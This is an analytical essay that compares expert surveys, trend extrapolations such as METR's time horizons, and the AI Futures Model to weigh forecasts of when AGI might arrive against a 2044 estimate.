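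Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the 2040 median, because they supplied 42 per cent of the replies and had the earliest median for a 50 per cent chance. The other three groups' medians for that chance were between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as 2040 to 2050, which includes Abbott's 2044.

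The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people ticked it for the 50 per cent question and 28, about one in six, for the 90 per cent question. If those 28 answers are counted as later than any date, the median for a 90 per cent chance moves beyond 2075.

People who thought the subject misguided may not have replied. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI research, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether the absence of people like him had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, too few to tell. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make a well-founded prediction.

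Polls at AGI conferences have a more obvious sampling problem, because attendees have usually decided that general AI is worth working on. At the 2009 conference, 21 participants filled in a questionnaire. They gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation, and that by 2045 a machine would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

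A different audience could give a very different answer. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". That question set a higher standard than the later ones, but that probably does not explain the whole gap.

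Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever they are made. Abbott's figure fits this pattern exactly. If experts always gave that answer, the predicted date would move back a year every year and would carry no information. Since then, however, the answer in the main survey of AI researchers has varied, from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

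### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran those three surveys with outside collaborators. For the 2023 survey, the group looked up people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, offered payment of $50, and received 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent. The full results appeared in a journal in October 2025, so a citation dated 2025 may refer to opinions from 2023.

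| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues, but researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest, so the new sample does not explain the shift. Because the forecast can change this much in little more than a year, it is a poor basis for choosing between dates a decade apart, such as 2044 and 2054.

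The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, but they disagreed widely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined their individual answers. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20, but 15 per cent said seven or less and another 15 per cent said 50 or more. The 2023 survey had a narrower margin of error than the 2022 survey because more people took part, not because their views had converged.

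It isn't clear how much these researchers know about the question. They understand the technology, but only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. In all three surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, which suggests that the answers reflect more than technical evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that experts have often been poor at forecasting their own subjects.

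A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts looked for this bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Grace, the survey's lead author, defends the method in *FAQ*, pointing out that another survey of researchers was 53 per cent larger but had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

### Every task and every occupation

In all three surveys, the dates for these two nearly equivalent milestones are more than 60 years apart. That gap is harder to explain than the change in either date from one survey to the next.

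*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives no firm explanation for the gap. If respondents understood both questions to describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording changed the answers. But the questions also differed in smaller ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and only the FAOL question came after respondents had been asked to name a job that would be slow to automate.

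That preparation may have improved the FAOL answers, because someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is less likely to overlook it. It also makes the question more like Abbott's forecast, which depends on the slowest field. However, the job respondents had in mind may have been slow to automate for reasons unrelated to invention, such as the need for skilled hands. FAOL covers all physical work, including surgery and plumbing, so 2116 is probably far too late a date for a machine that only has to match researchers at mental work.

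### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also tested two wordings of each question. It asked half the respondents how many years would pass before HLMI became 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and asked the other half how likely HLMI would be within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The survey assigned the two versions at random, so the two halves should have held similar opinions on average. The group asked to name years put even odds at 2040, 17 years away, while the group asked to name probabilities put them at 2057, 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same bias.

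In the answers that Adamczewski extracted, the median estimate of when HLMI would be 50 per cent likely was 20 years away. But when respondents were asked how likely HLMI would be in 20 years, the median answer was 30 per cent, and the median reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. The published date of 2047 combines these two sets of answers.

Neither version of the question is clearly the right one. People asked for the year when the chance reaches 90 per cent may feel pushed towards certainty, since the wording implies that such a year exists, while people asked for the chance within ten years may give a low number out of caution. Müller and Bostrom asked for years, which produced earlier dates than asking for probabilities in all the AI Impacts surveys. If the same effect applied to their respondents, a survey that asked for probabilities would have given Abbott a later date, perhaps by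 a decade or more.

### Combining the answers

Each respondent gave only three points, such as a 10 per cent chance in 5 years, 50 per cent in 20 and 90 per cent in 50. To get a single forecast, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone by year *t*, the combined forecast from *n* people is

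*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half.

A few extreme answers can distort an average of dates. In the 2023 data, the mean number of years to a 50 per cent chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but the mean can still differ widely from the median. If three experts put the probability of reaching a milestone by some year at 0, 10 and 80 per cent, the mean is 30 per cent and the median is 10 per cent, and it isn't obvious which better represents the group.

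The choice of how to combine answers matters for full automation of labor (FAOL) because opinion is so divided. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near either zero or certainty, so an average describes a view that few of them held.

Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean and combines the answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) into a single forecast, which gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 20 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2047 and 80 per cent by 2110. The survey's headline date could therefore be 2047 or 2073, depending on the method. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but moderate confidence that combining the two questions is better than keeping them separate.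 Combining them makes sense if the answers differ only because of the questions' wording, but less sense if the people who answered about occupations had noticed a real obstacle.

He also found that reports of the survey quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which has made experts seem to expect automation sooner than their answers as a whole suggest. He recommends saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, instead of quoting a single year.

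### The expert panel of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters, forecast whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that it will. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

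The date of 2050 is easy to misread as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance gives

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent. Even odds require a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the date at about 2057. The calculation is rough, because it multiplies the median answers to two questions and the same person need not have given both.

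The panel will also decide when AGI has arrived, which requires more than half of the panellists to agree that it exists under the definition they were given. This avoids the impossible task of testing a machine in every non-physical occupation, but it makes the forecast a prediction of the panel's future opinion. Panellists might take years to agree that a machine met the definition, or might accept one that failed in a few occupations they knew little about. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will be slow to agree should therefore give a later date.

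That may partly explain why LEAP's date is no earlier than the HLMI date from 2023, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. Another possible reason is that the groups differed, since AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research. The comparison therefore cannot show whether expert opinion moved between 2023 and 2026.

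LEAP asked the same panellists one question twice, in mid-2025 and again in this round. They rated how important AI was likely to be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The averages rose much less abruptly than researchers' forecast dates had moved between 2022 and 2023.

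Participants in open forecasting tournaments expected AGI earlier. The median forecast on the platform Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Participants choose which questions to answer, so those who follow AI most closely may influence the median disproportionately.

### The chance of Abbott's date

To compare the surveys with Abbott's estimate, it helps to use the probability each survey gives its own milestone by 2044, because a median date provides little information about the probability by other years. The figures below are approximate because they come from drawing a straight line between the nearest published points.

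| Survey | Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040 | About 55% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | About 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | About 45% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | About 15% |
| Adamczewski's reanalysis of 2023 | HLMI and FAOL combined | 2073 | Below 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | About 2057 | About 30% |

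Abbott's date has the best odds in the survey he used, but even there they are only slightly above 50%, so his "perhaps" was justified. By the time he wrote, AI researchers in the 2016 survey had already given a much later date, 2061, although for a more demanding milestone.

Some of the low figures in the table are not evidence against him, because most of the milestones require more than his does. HLMI and FAOL, for example, include physical work. A respondent who doubted that robots would be repairing roofs by 2044 could still have expected AI to be designing catalysts by then. But his fourth phase requires companies to hand their research to the machines, and the survey questions cover only what the machines can do.

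### Questions closer to invention

The general milestones above combine research with every other kind of work. In its surveys, AI Impacts also asked about one research occupation, AI researcher, along with truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks and sell goods well before they could take over surgery or AI research.

But the expected date for AI researcher was earlier than in 2016, while the dates for the other three occupations had moved later. The respondents know this job best because it is their own, though they may also find it hard to imagine a machine doing it. Computers can run many of the experiments in AI research, so even a reliable date for that field would probably be too early for metallurgy or mechanical design.

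Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median result of this calculation was 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to both Abbott's date and the HLMI date. The calculation assumes a constant speed, although 60 per cent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

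The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since done both mathematical tasks. The order of these predictions, as well as their dates, matters for Abbott's forecast because it shows that many researchers expected original technical work to be one of the last things a machine would learn.

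The newest survey with a question about discovery is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It found that 91 per cent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. In 2009, participants in the AGI conference gave even odds that AI would be capable of Nobel-level research by 2045.

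PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026, 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll, and the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. As in the other surveys, the question was about technical ability, not use.

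The 91 per cent is a share of people, not a probability, and it would be the same if each of those employees thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 only slightly more likely than not. The respondents had also chosen to work at an AI company and had a financial interest in its success at the time of the poll. They use the most advanced systems every day, and Sacher and colleagues chose them for their closeness to the technology, but the survey cannot separate what they have learned since joining from what they already believed.

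The public's percentages leave out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent of those asked, depending on the question. If the share was in that range for the Nobel question, between 31 and 34 per cent of all the adults asked expected such a discovery by 2030. Employees had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about how fast it will improve. They differed just as much about their own work. Employed adults thought on average that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that fills 28 per cent of their working hours, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at 75 per cent. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Many of Anthropic's employees build software or do research,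 so their answers are among the closest available to a forecast by technical workers of their own replacement. But they come from one company, in an industry where AI is already strong.

A Nobel-level discovery is a much higher standard than Abbott's in that the average researcher never makes one, but a lower standard in that one discovery in one field would be enough. AI could meet it in 2030 and still be unable to replace the average mechanical engineer, so even the employees' optimism does not imply that Abbott's fourth phase will begin 14 years early.

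Morning Consult repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 to 44 per cent, the largest change on any question, according to PyTorchKR. The interviews ended about two weeks before OpenAI published the first of its autumn results on the Fourier transform and multiplication.

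## Forecasts from trends, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters can also estimate a date by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend to a level of ability they consider decisive. The best-known forecasts of this kind give dates well before Abbott's 2044, some as early as 2027. They rest mostly on evidence from software, and the forecasters have revised their dates by years at a time.

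### The length of task that AI can complete

Many trend forecasts use a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where "length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

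P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80 per cent.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. That earlier rate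 multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while the newer one multiplies it by ten.

The figures for long tasks are rougher than those for short ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those long tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November report added much longer tasks, also with estimated human times.

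Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with answers that a program can score, and its testers start each task with no background, much as a new employee would. A horizon of a week therefore does not mean that AI can do any employee's work for a week. Even within software, the horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third.

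AI does worse when the work depends on judgement. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, in April of 2025. Its AI Futures Model turns trends like METR's into dates for a series of milestones:

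- Automated coder: an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher: an AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

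The model first estimates when an automated coder will arrive. The original version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to a length that the authors thought sufficient. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

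A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If *u*₀ is the uplift today and the part of it above 1 doubles every *d* months, the uplift after *t* months is

*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) · 2^(*t*/*d*).

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that today's uplift is 2 and doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Reaching that level would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

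The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4, but self-reports deserve particular caution. Sarma and colleagues note in their review for RAND that experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, a year later than Kokotajlo's estimate.

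Once AI can do the coding, progress depends on judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls "research taste". The group assumes that the best researchers' judgement is worth about four times that of the median researcher, and estimates how quickly AI will move up that range. AI improves faster as it takes over more of the research, and the model projects this feedback forward to TED-AI and then superintelligence. The August version slows the feedback somewhat, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better training methods.

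The early milestones therefore describe work inside an AI company. Only TED-AI corresponds to Abbott's AGI, and it requires more skill, since Abbott's AGI only has to be comparable to the average researcher.

### How the authors' dates have moved

| Time of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the writing of *AI 2027* | AGI in about 2027 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Late 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
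| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Lifland explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario began.

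The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, chiefly that METR's revised measurements showed faster growth and that new models had continued that growth. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. Over ten doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by 15 months, compared with about six months for the lower requirement.

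In August the dates hardly changed, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar answers. The same people chose the inputs to all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The shift in November was abrupt. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone had made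 progress faster by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. If those estimates are right, a machine that meets Abbott's definition could arrive about 16 years before his date.

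Their August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. They therefore concluded that the model was wrong, though they could not yet tell where. Their new dates rest largely on one estimate for one company. METR called the 80 per cent figure a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Simpler extrapolations in the November update still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion does not depend on the faulty model alone.

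All these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition explicitly adopted in August. If regulation or a pause does slow it, the actual dates would be later than forecast.

### Forecasting platforms and company leaders

| Who | When stated | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, under the platform's own test | About 2033 |
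| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Within one to two years |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | Late 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |

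Sarma and colleagues collected these dates. The Metaculus median was about 2070 as recently as 2020. A question on a forecasting platform must eventually be settled, so it has to replace AGI with a list of specific tests. Such a list is usually easier to satisfy than AGI in the full sense, which makes the platform's dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also use their predictions to raise money. Anthropic's forecast window had just opened by December 2026, and the evidence was mixed. AI had solved mathematical problems that the best specialists had failed to solve for decades. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it would expect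 of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

### From software to the laboratory

In the AI Futures Model, AI first becomes superhuman at AI research, then builds systems that are better at everything else, including chemistry and mechanical engineering. Many AI researchers find the early part of this path plausible. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in 2025, and 17 described a progression from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. The interviewees disagreed about the timing and what would follow, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

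If progress in other fields follows the same kind of trend as in software, a field that starts behind may lag by only a few years. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, at different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon in some branch of engineering is a hundredth of the horizon in software, that branch is log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings behind. This is a lag of about two years at the recent rate and nearly four at the old one, both short compared with the 18 years left until 2044.

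This reassuring calculation assumes there is a trend to extend. Companies have made AI better at software largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the score. The method is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A standard wear test for an artificial hip flexes the joint five million times, which takes 58 days at one cycle a second. Better AI might learn more from each test or replace some tests with simulations, but the growth of the software horizon does not show how much either would help.

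Most laboratory work also has no equivalent of METR's measurements. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a circuit board and a car transmission among its demonstrations. These are closer to inventing than a coding test is, but OpenAI chose them, and the announcement gives no timed comparison with professional engineers.

Trend forecasts are therefore most informative about fields in which a computer can check the result. For a field like metallurgy, they give a date by which AI may be good enough at general reasoning to start learning what else the field requires, but little indication of how long that learning will take.

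### Forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In 2025 the median member of the LEAP expert panel gave AI a 20 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. That result favours a forecast of 80 per cent over the panel's median by four to one, though one event cannot show that 20 per cent was wrong. The panel had disagreed sharply even about 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance by then at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

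The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

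The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's old long-run figure, although the recent trend was much faster. They may have expected progress to slow, or not have known that it had sped up. The same panel's median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success was 2030. Starting from the May figure, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the old rate of growth.

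An earlier round had a similar result. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was only five of the set's 15 problems, and other models had already solved three of the 15 between them. But the institute had also found experts and superforecasters too cautious about three older tests.

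Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 made the same kind of error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents that complete a week's work can do both, well before 2028.

People who follow AI closely have made more accurate forecasts. In an AI Digest survey at the start of 2025, 421 volunteers forecast that year's results, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

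| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
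| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the survey's participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. By late 2026 even the hardest part of FrontierMath was no longer useful as a test, because GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on it.

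Half of the volunteers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Those who expected it later forecast the test scores just as well as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy on one year's scores does not help in choosing between early and late dates for AGI, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, taken naively, the volunteers' accuracy means the world is on track for HLMI by 2030. Some people expect late dates because they think high test scores mean little for general ability, and events in 2025 did not settle whether they are right.

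### Forecasts of AI's use in the world

The volunteers made larger errors about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the three companies' actual revenue and over three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold the following year, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

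*AI 2027* was also more accurate about AI progress than about politics. By August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. The group had expected China to merge its leading AI projects by the middle of 2026, which did not happen, and its largest numerical error was again about public concern.

Revenue shows that people pay for AI, but not how much of their work it does. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. The most relevant measure for inventing would be the share of research projects that companies give to machines, but none of these forecasts covers it. The closest estimate is *AI 2027*'s, of how much AI speeds up software research.

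Predictions of general intelligence have a much worse record than predictions of test scores, and they have erred by being too early rather than too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Neither man had measurements like today's, so their failure is weak evidence against a modern extrapolation, but better evidence against trusting an expert's impression that the remaining problems are small.

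### RAND's criticisms of the methods

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for RAND in late 2025 and early 2026, with language models doing most of the drafting and people checking the result. They give the direction of the forecasts a high reliability rating, because surveys, forecasting platforms and models had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. They give trends in computing power and investment the same high rating, and specific dates a low one.

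Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived. In one analysis of 95 past predictions, the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

Sarma and colleagues are particularly critical of models based on computing power. The most influential, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Cotra's median was around 2050, while later analyses with updated figures give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can move the date by decades without making an obvious mistake. Individuals or small teams built most of these models, and outsiders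 have rarely tried to reproduce them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one step toward doing so, a METR researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

Tests of AI also have problems, because companies train their models to do well on popular tests and the questions sometimes leak into the training data. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its results. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, because predicting an early date attracts money and researchers to the field.

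Sarma and colleagues wrote in their review that AI could handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster trend in time horizons continued, or by the late 2020s at the older rate. METR's November measurements match the faster projection. The review also proposed that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-week horizon would reach four weeks by mid-2027.

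### The case for long timelines

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become. They learn by predicting text, so in his view they have no internal model of how the world behaves, no grounding in the senses, and little ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn by observing the world and predicting its general features. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning of any kind will be enough. In the strongest version of this argument, today's systems could not even invent their own successors, because they cannot make the conceptual leap required.

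AI's recent mathematical proofs are strong evidence against the claim about conceptual leaps, at least where a proof can confirm that the leap succeeded. They are not evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world, which matters more for inventors because someone designing a gearbox has to understand how its parts will move and wear.

Other sceptics accept the trend but expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed to companies' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that companies may also run short of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. AI-generated training data could make up for some of that shortage.

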